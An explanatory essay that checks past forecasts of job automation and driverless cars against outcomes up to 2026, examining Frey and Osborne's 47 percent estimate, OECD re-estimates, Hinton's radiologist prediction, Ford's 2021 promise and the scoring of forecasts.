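# How Well Forecasts of Job Automation and Self-Driving Cars Held Up, 2013 to 2026

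## What was forecast and how a forecast is scored

In the 2010s, rapid progress in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data rather than following programmed rules) led researchers, companies and institutions to publish forecasts about work and transport. Some forecasts estimated the share of jobs that machines could take over, and others gave the year when cars would drive themselves. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened, including three that readers outside the field may remember.

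- Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation. They set no firm date, and over the next five years employment in their high-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent, by the reckoning of Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*.
- In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel and no pedals, working for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service by 2021, as Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported. Ford had no such car in service when 2021 ended.
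- Also in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The United States now has about 10 percent more active radiologists than it had ten years ago, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, interviewed.

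### Four claims in one headline

People who write that "AI will replace radiologists" usually combine four claims: a machine can do a task, a product that does it exists, the product is widely used, and employment falls. Any of these can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own outcome data.

| Claim | Data for hospital or office work | Data for driving |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do the task | Accuracy on cases the developers did not pick | Trips without human help, under stated conditions |
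| A product exists | Regulatory clearances, sales | Permits, a service open to paying riders |
| The product is in wide use | Share of workers using it, share of cases it handles | Number of trips, vehicles and cities |
| Employment falls | Headcounts, vacancies, hours | Number of working drivers |

A demonstration, in which a system does a task under conditions its makers chose, supports only the claim that the system can do the task. Deployment means regular use by paying customers with no person standing by in the vehicle or at the task. Employment data measure the net change after all gains and losses, so a technology can remove many jobs (gross displacement) in an occupation that still grows.

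Radiology is unusual in having decent data on all four claims. On the task, Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. However, a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Mousa quotes a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of those piloting or deploying it reported a high degree of success. Employment moved in the opposite direction from the forecast, and in 2025 US training programmes in diagnostic radiology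 offered a record 1,208 positions.

So Hinton was partly right about the task and wrong about the job. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, similarly separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

The claims also do not always come true in order, so wide use of a machine can be poor evidence that it does the task well. Mousa recounts that the FDA approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and that by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 screenings from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

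Forecasters themselves can blur the difference between showing that a product exists and showing that it has reduced employment. The algorithm behind the 47 percent figure rated waiters as automatable where the human experts had not. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the algorithm right. One chain shows that the product exists, but only employment statistics can show whether restaurants employ fewer waiters.

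### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be fully scored if it states an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the test for whether the event happened. None of the three famous forecasts had all four.

Ford came closest to making a forecast that could be scored. It named an event and a year but no probability, and accounts of the event differed. In *Looking Further*, Ford promised a vehicle "in commercial operation" within geo-fenced areas, meaning areas with a fixed digital boundary. Mobility Engineering's *Ford Promises Full-Autonomous Car in 2021* described the promise as mass production. A few cars circling a business park would have met the first description but not the second. The difference did not matter in the end because Ford did not come near meeting either one.

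Hinton's forecast had something like a probability ("completely obvious") and two dates: five years, and then, as quoted in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years". The event was less clear. Hinton said that deep learning, the form of machine learning he helped to develop, was going to "do better than radiologists", but he didn't specify the task. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reported that he said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction. If a win on a single benchmark were enough, CheXNet arguably met the test within about a year. Hinton's concession about timing suggests he had something larger in mind.

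The 47 percent estimate is the hardest of the three to score. Frey and Osborne described the jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They published a probability for each of 702 occupations, but conceded in the technical part of the paper that the truth "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised". Under that rule, the estimate for an occupation can be confirmed but never refuted. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction". This is fair to most of the paper, where they said explicitly that they were not forecasting changes in the mix of occupations. It is less fair to the passages where they argued that truck driving and legal writing would "soon" be automated, and that machines would probably replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

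On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions running to 2050 and promised to score them every New Year's Day. Most are dated "no earlier than" a given year or "by" a given year, and some have both limits. For several robots, he also gave separate dates for the laboratory and the market. His earliest dates for a robot that can get around almost any US home, for example, are 2026 for a lab demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

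Even the predictions on this list were open to dispute. One was that a driverless taxi service would operate in a major US city no earlier than 2022. In his review two years later, Brooks (2020) declined to count the cars that Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running without drivers in Chandler, Arizona. He wrote that Chandler is a suburb, that only approved riders could use the service, that a remote human safety driver covered every ride, and that the cars did not run in the rain. The original entry did specify a major city, but it also allowed for weather restrictions, so his objection about rain is odd. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident he was in each date.

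### Weaker tests for incomplete forecasts

A forecast with no date can still be tested on how it ranks occupations. Automation risk is the estimated probability that machines could do an occupation, and Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk at 0.7 or above. If their estimates are informative, employment should grow more slowly in higher-risk occupations, whatever the economy as a whole is doing. Coelli and Borland checked this for 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7 percent in high-risk occupations and about 11 percent in the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could explain it.

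The result of a ranking test also depends on how the averages are calculated. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for about 70 occupations. It found an average fall of 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the moderate-risk group, the reverse of the predicted order. But the high-risk average gives every occupation equal weight, including models, an occupation whose employment rose by 131 percent. Without that occupation, the high-risk group also shows an average fall of about 6 percent.

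A forecast with vague wording or no stated probability may still have a direction clear enough to check. Advice to stop training radiologists implies that the need for them will shrink, but the need grew. Hinton's defence that he had the direction right holds for reading images, where AI does more each year, but not for the number of radiologists.

If a forecast gives a clear date, we can also measure how late it was. If the event has not happened yet, we know only the minimum delay. A promise for 2021 that was still unmet at the end of 2026 would be at least five years late. Revisions to a forecast are also evidence. Brooks tracked a 2017 collection of driverless-car forecasts and found that by January 2020 none had come true and several executives had already moved their dates back. The revisions were more informative than the misses because many of the original dates had not yet arrived.

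### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

When a forecaster does state probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose someone in 2016 had made the three forecasts below. The probabilities are invented, but the outcomes are real.

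| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford has a car without a steering wheel in commercial ride-hailing by the end of 2021 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The US has fewer active radiologists in 2026 than in 2016 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The FDA has authorised at least 500 AI devices in radiology by the end of 2025 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.34, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.45. Answering 0.5 every time would have given a better score, 0.25. Most of the total comes from the first line, because squaring penalizes a confident miss heavily.

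The base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before, is a better benchmark than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25 and is too easy to beat. If companies had kept one in ten of their past promises about wholly new kinds of vehicle, someone who always answered 0.1 could expect a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A score of 0.15 on such questions would be better than 0.25 but worse than the base rate alone. With new technology, it is hard to decide which past events are of the same kind. A carmaker's dates for its next ordinary model and for a car nobody has built before probably have very different base rates.

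Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy should occur. Most people who made famous predictions about automation made only a few, which is far too few to judge their calibration. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster can achieve it by always giving the base rate, which doesn't help anyone tell which events will happen.

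### O*NET and the SAE levels

Most job forecasts rest on O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation involves and now has 1,016 occupational titles. The data come largely from surveys of workers and experts, who rate each job on standard scales. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery is a high one. Researchers combine these ratings into exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist with. The scores don't estimate when jobs will be lost or how many. O*NET was not designed for this purpose, and the results can be strange. Frey and Osborne mention earlier attempts to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, in which lawyers and judges ranked among the easiest to move and data-entry clerks were virtually impossible to move.

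For cars, the common scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sorts driving systems by how much of the driving the human still has to do:

- Level 0: the human does all of it, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system steers or controls speed, but not both together.
- Level 2: the system does both, and the human must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3: the system drives under certain conditions, and the human must take over when it signals.
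- Level 4: the system needs no human driver within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which it may work.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* placed Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2 and Ford's planned car at Level 4, so Ford's "fully autonomous" never meant a car that could go anywhere. The levels also don't measure how safely a system drives or how large its operating domain is. A shuttle confined to one car park and a taxi covering a whole city can both be Level 4.

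### Famous forecasts are a biased sample

Forecasters may nearly always expect too much too soon, but famous forecasts like the three above are poor evidence for it, because people remember the bold ones. By August 2019 Frey and Osborne's study had over 4,100 citations. Osborne and Frey point to two rival estimates built on their method, 9 percent and 14 percent, and neither became widely known. Forecasts also get bolder when they are retold. The New Statesman attached the 47 percent to the 2030s, a firmer date than the paper gives.

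Cautious forecasts get less attention, whether they turn out right or wrong. In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors predicted that humans would keep five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term. Their forecast is far less famous than Hinton's but was much closer to what happened. Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. Frey and Osborne quote a 2004 book in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

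A famous forecast can even change the outcome it predicts. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. A forecast that scares off trainees may add to the shortage that later makes it look wrong.

The best protection against selective scoring is to score whole sets of forecasts written down in advance: all 702 occupations rather than just telemarketers, every entry on Brooks's list, every answer in a survey. Even a complete set is shaped by its author's purpose. Brooks chose his predictions to slow down what he saw as irrational exuberance, so a good score for him is partly a result of that choice.

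## How job automation risk was estimated

Most later estimates of automation risk, including the much lower ones, build on the expert judgements or the probabilities for 702 occupations that Frey and Osborne published in 2013, so weaknesses in that study carried over into them.

Frey and Osborne started from a distinction economists had used since 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. Routine tasks follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had extended automation beyond routine tasks, because a system could now learn patterns from data without anyone stating the rules. They thought almost any task could already be automated technically, given enough data, unless it required perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative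 intelligence, or social intelligence. Their probabilities are meant to reflect how much each occupation depends on these three engineering bottlenecks.

### From 70 hand labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne made their estimates in four stages. In the first, in early 2013, they met a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford University's engineering department, and together they labelled 70 occupations by hand, using the task lists and job descriptions in O*NET. They judged whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do each job's tasks if enough data were available. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought all of its tasks were automatable, and otherwise a 0. Frey and Osborne included only the occupations whose labels they felt most sure about. Of the 70, 37 got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, loan officers and accountants.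 Surgeons, clergy, plumbers, economists and waiters were among those that got a 0.

In the second stage, they chose nine O*NET traits to stand for the three bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET traits |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

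Frey and Osborne then needed a classifier, a program that learns from the 70 labelled occupations to estimate how likely any other occupation is to deserve a 1, given its nine traits. The simplest suitable classifier, logistic regression, gives each trait a fixed weight and adds up the results. They preferred a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that occupations with similar traits should get similar scores. Because it has no fixed weights, a trait can count for a lot in one kind of job and for little in another. If an occupation is very different from all the labelled ones, its probability drifts back towards 0.5.

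The height of the surface at a given point, f, can be any number. A logistic function turns it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A height of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a height of 2 gives about 0.88, and a height of 4 gives about 0.98.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne fitted it to a random half of the 70 labels, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.894 and logistic regression 0.827. This is good evidence that the group's labels follow a pattern in the nine traits, but not that the labels are right, because the researchers compared the predictions only with other labels from the same group.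 If the group had been too ready to call jobs automatable, every random half would have had the same bias, so the test would not have revealed it. Frey and Osborne nevertheless took the result to mean that the choice of the 70 occupations hardly mattered.

In the third stage, Frey and Osborne calculated probabilities for all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had already labelled. They treated the labels as noisy measurements, so the classifier's result could differ from the label, as it did for waiters, who ended up at 0.94. Hunters and trappers went from a label of 0 to a probability of 0.77, and surveyors went from 1 to 0.38. Frey and Osborne regarded such changes as corrections of probable labelling mistakes. The changes may equally be classifier errors, and it is hard to tell without an outside measure of automatability.

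Finally, "The Future of Employment" grouped the occupations by their probability of automation and added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. The high-risk group, with probabilities above 0.7, made up 47 percent of employment, which became the paper's widely cited figure. The medium group, between 0.3 and 0.7, made up 19 percent, and the low group 33 percent.

### What Frey and Osborne claimed, and how others used it

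Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, as well as the common case in which a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees time for the rest. Their estimates cover only jobs that existed in 2010, not new kinds of work. The 2017 journal version has the same disclaimers.

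They were less consistent about time. They described the time frame as an "unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" in the results and as "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two" in the conclusion. Neither came from the calculation, because the workshop group judged the equipment of 2013 and the classifier has no variable for time. The time frame seems to be their own judgement of how long the bottlenecks would last. For perception and manipulation, they cited a robotics roadmap to support the view that the main problems would probably not be fully solved within a decade or two.

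In their 2018 reply to critics, Osborne and Frey compared their 47 percent estimate with a hypothetical one from 1900, when over 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture. The share is now under 2 percent. The comparison makes their estimate look less outlandish, but the decline of farm work took more than a century, and people found other jobs in the meantime. If the estimate describes a similarly slow change, it supports almost no conclusion about the 2020s or 2030s.

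Many users of the study drew such conclusions anyway. Coelli and Borland list reports on Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Africa and several other countries that used the US probabilities to predict job losses, along with the World Bank's 2016 *World Development Report*, which covered 40 developing countries. Researchers usually took the US probability for each occupation and counted how many people in their own country worked in the high-risk ones. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, cite estimates of about 35 percent for Finland, 59 percent for Germany, and between 45 and more than 60 percent across Europe. Because this method gave each occupation the same risk in every country, the estimates could differ only because countries had different mixes of occupations.

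Even careful critics used the language of forecasts. Coelli and Borland quote Frey and Osborne's disclaimer and accept that it limits what one can fairly test, but their paper's subtitle refers to "predictions of potential job loss".

### How much depends on the cut-off

Frey and Osborne gave no reason for choosing 0.7 as the high-risk cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share at other cut-offs. They also replaced the Gaussian process with two versions of logistic regression, one simple and one that allowed for curved relationships and some interaction between traits.

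| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simple logistic model | Extended logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

(The figure at 0.7 is 48 percent instead of 47, probably because Coelli and Borland counted only employees and left out the self-employed.)

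Frey and Osborne's probabilities could support any headline from "a third of jobs" to "two thirds of jobs", depending only on the cutoff for high risk. At the study's cutoff of 0.7, the choice of classifier matters less, and the simpler models put more jobs at high risk, so the unusual statistical method does not explain why the headline was so large.

A cut-off also makes a small difference in probability matter a great deal. Drivers of light trucks and delivery vans, whom the workshop group had labelled automatable, got a probability of 0.69, so none of them count towards the 47 percent. Drivers of heavy trucks got 0.79, so they all count. Frey and Osborne could have avoided this by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by its probability and adding up the results, but that would have required more confidence in the exact probabilities than they seem to have had.

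### Objections to the hand labels

Coelli and Borland mostly criticize the 70 labels, because every later step depends on them. Their best example is accountants and auditors, an occupation labeled 1, which meant that machines could do all of its tasks with the equipment of 2013. The O*NET task list for this occupation includes interviewing workers, supervising audits, conferring with company officials and developing record-keeping systems. Anyone who had read the list closely would probably have disagreed with the label. Later progress in AI does not make it correct, because the question was about the technology of the time.

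The group also assumed that enough data would be available, which left out the work of finding information, a large part of the job for many skilled workers. Coelli and Borland counted 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that the group had labelled automatable, and 12 of them scored average or higher on O*NET's measures of "getting information".

Coelli and Borland also suspect that specialists in a technology tend to overrate its effects. This seems plausible, but their evidence comes from other fields, such as surgeons' judgements of their own treatments, and none of it concerns the Oxford group. Frey and Osborne did not report how they combined the experts' opinions or how often the experts disagreed, so outsiders cannot check whether the group had this bias.

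The labels largely reproduce the old distinction between routine and non-routine work, although Frey and Osborne had presented their approach as a way to get past it. Coelli and Borland's appendix sorts the 70 occupations into those two groups. Of the 20 routine occupations, all but plumbers got a 1, compared with 18 of the 50 non-routine ones. This overlap probably helps explain why Frey and Osborne's probabilities added little to the older measure when Coelli and Borland tested both against later employment.

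Frey and Osborne did not explain in any detail why they chose these nine traits from O*NET's 246 job characteristics over candidates such as writing or complex problem-solving. Some of these supposed obstacles to automation are also most common in the occupations with the highest estimated risk. In Frey and Osborne's figures, manual dexterity averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones. Watch repairers and hand sewers, whose work depends on manual dexterity, both have an estimated automation probability of 0.99.

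Coelli and Borland found much the same pattern for finger and manual dexterity with their logistic models, and concluded that the labels were the likely cause. The pattern is less damaging than it sounds, because jobs that need skilled hands often need little originality or persuasion, which raises their estimated probability of automation. When Coelli and Borland related the labels to all nine traits at once, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces did lower the chance of a job being labelled 1, as the theory requires, though finger dexterity still raised it. They note a remaining doubt in a footnote. A high enough score on one bottleneck trait should block automation by itself, but it isn't clear that the classifier can represent this. The watch repairers suggest that it may not.

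### The two waves

Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations automated first. Most occupations had a probability near 0 or 1, so they inferred two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. The first wave would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and most production workers. The second would not come until machines had creative and social intelligence.

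Coelli and Borland argue that the gap in the middle is much more likely a by-product of the method. The logistic function squeezes every height above 3 into probabilities between 0.95 and 1, and every height below -3 into probabilities between 0 and 0.05. If the classifier can separate the 37 occupations labelled 1 from the 33 labelled 0 reasonably well, it will push most occupations towards one end or the other, however technology develops.

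Osborne and Frey (2018) attributed the clustering instead to the model's high confidence, which they said was justified by its success on held-out labels. That is a fair defence of the probabilities as guesses about labels, but it doesn't support the timeline. All the labels referred to early 2013. If a probability of 0.98 rather than 0.75 means only that a label is more certain, there is no reason to expect machines to reach that occupation earlier.

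### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Two people with the same job title can do quite different things all day. Frey and Osborne had acknowledged that their method ignored this. Arntz and colleagues, who were working for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to take it into account with the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which individual workers report the tasks they do. Their calculation went as follows:

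1. They took the American workers in the survey and matched them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The survey gave only broad occupation groups, so each worker had several possible probabilities.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks and from other facts, including education, income, sex and the size of the firm.
3. For each worker, they gave more weight to the candidate probabilities that lay closest to the prediction, and fitted the regression again. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing.
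4. They treated the final prediction as the worker's own automation risk and counted the workers at 0.7 or above.
5. They applied the American equation to workers in 20 other countries.

The result was 9 percent both for the United States and on average across the 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. Applying the US probabilities to Germany had given 59 percent, about five times as high. Countries differed largely because people in the same occupation did different work. Austria's share was 3.2 percentage points higher than the American share, and almost none of that gap was due to its mix of occupations.

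Arntz and colleagues illustrate the argument with bookkeeping clerks, whose risk of automation Frey and Osborne had put at 98 percent. In a separate US survey, only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The share was 4 percent among retail salespeople, whose risk Frey and Osborne had put at 92 percent. But contact with people does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne give the example of cashiers, who deal with customers face to face but whose work self-service tills can take over. A shop can change how it sells things so that customers no longer need to talk to staff.

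Osborne and Frey similarly pointed out that tractors replaced farm workers after 1900 even though those workers' tasks varied somewhat from farm to farm. They doubted that the work of taxi drivers or cashiers varies enough to explain such a large drop. They also objected to including personal characteristics in the regression. Because the equation includes sex, education and income, it gives a female taxi driver with a doctorate a lower estimated risk than a man who has driven for decades, although a driverless taxi would replace either of them. This criticism seems logically right to me, but it applies only to the parts of the equation that describe the worker rather than the work.

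Coelli and Borland think the fall from 47 to 9 percent mainly reflects coarser data, because the survey has only 39 broad occupation groups where Frey and Osborne had 702 occupations. They doubt that differences between workers explain much of it. Suppose one broad group contains two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. If the occupations are scored separately, half of the workers are at high risk. But if the survey data combine them, and the workers' answers about tasks do not distinguish them well, everyone gets a prediction near 0.65 and nobody is at high risk.

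Arntz and colleagues show that Frey and Osborne's probabilities still cluster at the high and low ends when attached to the same survey, and that they move towards the middle once the calculation includes workers' tasks. But this compares raw probabilities with a regression's predictions, which normally vary less than the data used to fit it. Some of the movement would therefore have happened even if everyone in an occupation, such as bookkeeping, did the same work.

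### The OECD's 14 percent

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) dealt with part of this problem in *Automation, skills use and training*. They went back to the 70 expert labels and used survey questions that matched the original bottlenecks more closely. They linked the labels to tasks using the Canadian part of the survey, which has much finer occupation codes (Quintini, 2019, a conference presentation also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*). They also left out demographic variables. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk, ranging from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia.

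Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate of 14 percent is even more sensitive to the cut-off than Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Another 32 percent of jobs in their study had a risk between 0.5 and 0.7, and the median job had a risk of 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, they would have reported 46 percent, and Frey and Osborne would have reported 64 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries, but much of the disagreement comes from how many jobs fall just below 0.7.

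Osborne and Frey replied that the OECD model was linear and predicted held-out labels less well than theirs. They also asked for results by detailed occupation, to see whether truck drivers, for example, really differed so much from one another. Their model's better predictions are an advantage only to the extent that the labels are reliable. In *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018), Pouliakas used highly detailed job descriptions from a European survey and also estimated about 14 percent, so coarse occupation codes are unlikely to be the whole reason for the lower figures.

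Like the higher estimate, the lower one measured technical feasibility but was later presented as possible job losses. An OECD policy brief (2018) used the heading "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) converted the 14 percent into more than 66 million workers and referred to people losing their jobs. A press article reposted by beSpacific drew on the same study but put 210 million jobs at risk, because it also counted jobs that scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

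Arntz and colleagues had warned against this reading two years earlier, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can move to other tasks, and new technology also creates some jobs. They cite a German survey in which only 4 percent of firms had started or were about to start projects under the government's programme for digital industry. The OECD itself wrote, in another report that draws on Nedelkoska and Quintini's figures, that it was unclear how much of the estimated likelihood would materialise.

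### Later exposure scores

From 2018, economists also developed exposure scores that do not depend on the Oxford labels. In a review, the research group Epoch AI describes three that researchers have often compared. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured suitability for machine learning by having crowdsourced raters judge O*NET work activities against 23 questions, including whether it matters that the result comes from a human. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to track AI progress, to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Their score is high for jobs that rely on abilities related to those benchmarks. Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for similar pairs in descriptions of job tasks, so his score reflects what inventors were trying to patent. Researchers later used related methods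 to build scores for generative AI.

These scores often rate well-paid managers and professionals as more exposed than the older measures did, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in low-wage jobs. Concierges are among the most exposed occupations on Brynjolfsson's measure, though Frey and Osborne had given them a 0. Webb's most exposed occupations include optometrists, whom Frey and Osborne put at 0.14. The AI scores also disagree with one another. Epoch AI found that even the two most similar, Brynjolfsson's and Felten's, shared only 8 percent of their variation across occupations, and that the other pairs were uncorrelated. The scores may capture different aspects of AI, or some of them may be wrong. They also don't distinguish jobs that AI could take over from jobs in which it would help the worker, and they don't estimate when either would happen. Of the methods Epoch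 AI reviewed, only surveys that ask experts about future years provide dates.

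## Predicted risk against later employment and unemployment

Economists have compared automation risks and exposure scores with what happened to jobs afterwards. In most comparisons, the riskiest occupations did worse than the rest, usually growing more slowly rather than shrinking.

### Slower growth in US high-risk jobs

Coelli and Borland tested whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation explained any of the differences between occupations in employment growth from 2013 to 2018. They chose this easy test because employment in an occupation depends on much besides technology. Employment grew 7 percent in high-risk occupations and 11 percent in the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Using the full range of probabilities gives a clearer result. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0.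 If the probabilities were unrelated to employment growth, a gap that large would occur less than once in a hundred times.

Even so, the probabilities explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth across occupations, and the older idea of routine work could account for nearly all of that. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into four types, by whether the work is routine or non-routine and mental or manual, and added the types to the calculation. They also tried an index of routine work, which exists for 666 of the 701 occupations.

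| What the calculation included | Difference in growth between a probability of 1 and 0 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | −6.6 points | 2.4% |
| Probability and the four job types | −2.7 points | 8.4% |
| The four job types alone | – | 8.2% |
| Probability and the routine-work index | −1.6 points | 5.4% |
| The routine-work index alone | – | 5.3% |

Employment in routine mental work, meaning office support and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while employment in each of the other three types of work grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities put 81 percent of employment in routine mental work at high risk, against 12 percent in non-routine mental work, so their ranking largely overlaps with the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. A simple prediction that clerical jobs would do badly over those five years would have been about as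 accurate.

The estimate of 2.7 points has a wide margin of error, and the true difference could be anything from about 8 points less growth to 3 points more. Coelli and Borland found no extra information in the probabilities, but with this much uncertainty they couldn't rule it out. They got similar results when they measured growth from 2010, the year of the job data that Frey and Osborne used.

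Frey and Osborne's theory that needing perception and manipulation protects jobs from automation may have matched later employment slightly better than their probabilities did, which tended to be higher for jobs that need skilled hands. Coelli and Borland found that employment grew about 6 points less in the jobs that need perception and manipulation least than in those that need them moderately, as the theory would suggest. But employment also seems to have grown a little less in the jobs that need them most than in the middle group, so the evidence for the theory is weak.

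A rougher check by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, compared the risk scores with changes in employment over a longer period, up to the end of 2021. ITIF's *Oops* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss, which would mean that the scores explained about 7 percent of the variation. ITIF gives few details of its method and wrongly treats the 47 percent as a forecast of jobs eliminated within 20 years. Its figure is still small enough to be consistent with Coelli and Borland's.

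### A wider gap in 21 countries

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found a much larger difference between high-risk and low-risk jobs. They followed 38 broad occupation groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using the lower automation risks that Nedelkoska and Quintini had estimated for the OECD. Employment grew by 6 percent in the high-risk groups and by 18 percent in the low-risk ones.

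In this comparison, the "high-risk" groups are the riskier half of the 38, according to the OECD's policy brief of the same title (2021). In the average group, 18 percent of jobs were above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, and the line between the two halves falls at about that level. The riskier half therefore includes groups in which roughly four out of five jobs were not at high risk. Even among food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, only half the jobs were at high risk, and that group grew faster than any other except computing professionals.

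The OECD concluded that its estimates "were good predictors of subsequent employment growth". This is a reasonable claim about the order of occupations, but there are reasons to discount the size of the gap. The averages give every group equal weight, so forestry and fishery workers count as much as sales workers. Average growth across all groups was 12 percent with equal weights and 8.4 percent when larger groups counted for more. Georgieff and Milanez also didn't check whether routine work explains the gap, as it mostly did in the United States. Nedelkoska and Quintini published their estimates in 2018, when most of the seven years had already passed. Their survey data came from 2012 and their expert labels from 2013, so nothing suggests that they fitted the estimates to the outcome. But Georgieff and Milanez were testing a method on past data, not a forecast published in advance.

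The pattern disappears when one compares countries instead of occupations. Countries with a higher average risk did not have slower job growth, even after the OECD allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market rules. Hyee makes the stronger claim, in *Technological change and the labour market*, that employment grew faster in the countries with higher risk. One possible reason is that automation makes production cheaper, lower prices bring in more customers, and firms then need more workers overall. Labour productivity also rose faster in the higher-risk countries, which the OECD calls only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

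Whatever the reason, the result casts doubt on the national job-loss estimates built on such scores. Scores that rank occupations fairly well can still fail to predict a country's total job losses, because jobs lost in one occupation may be offset by new jobs in another.

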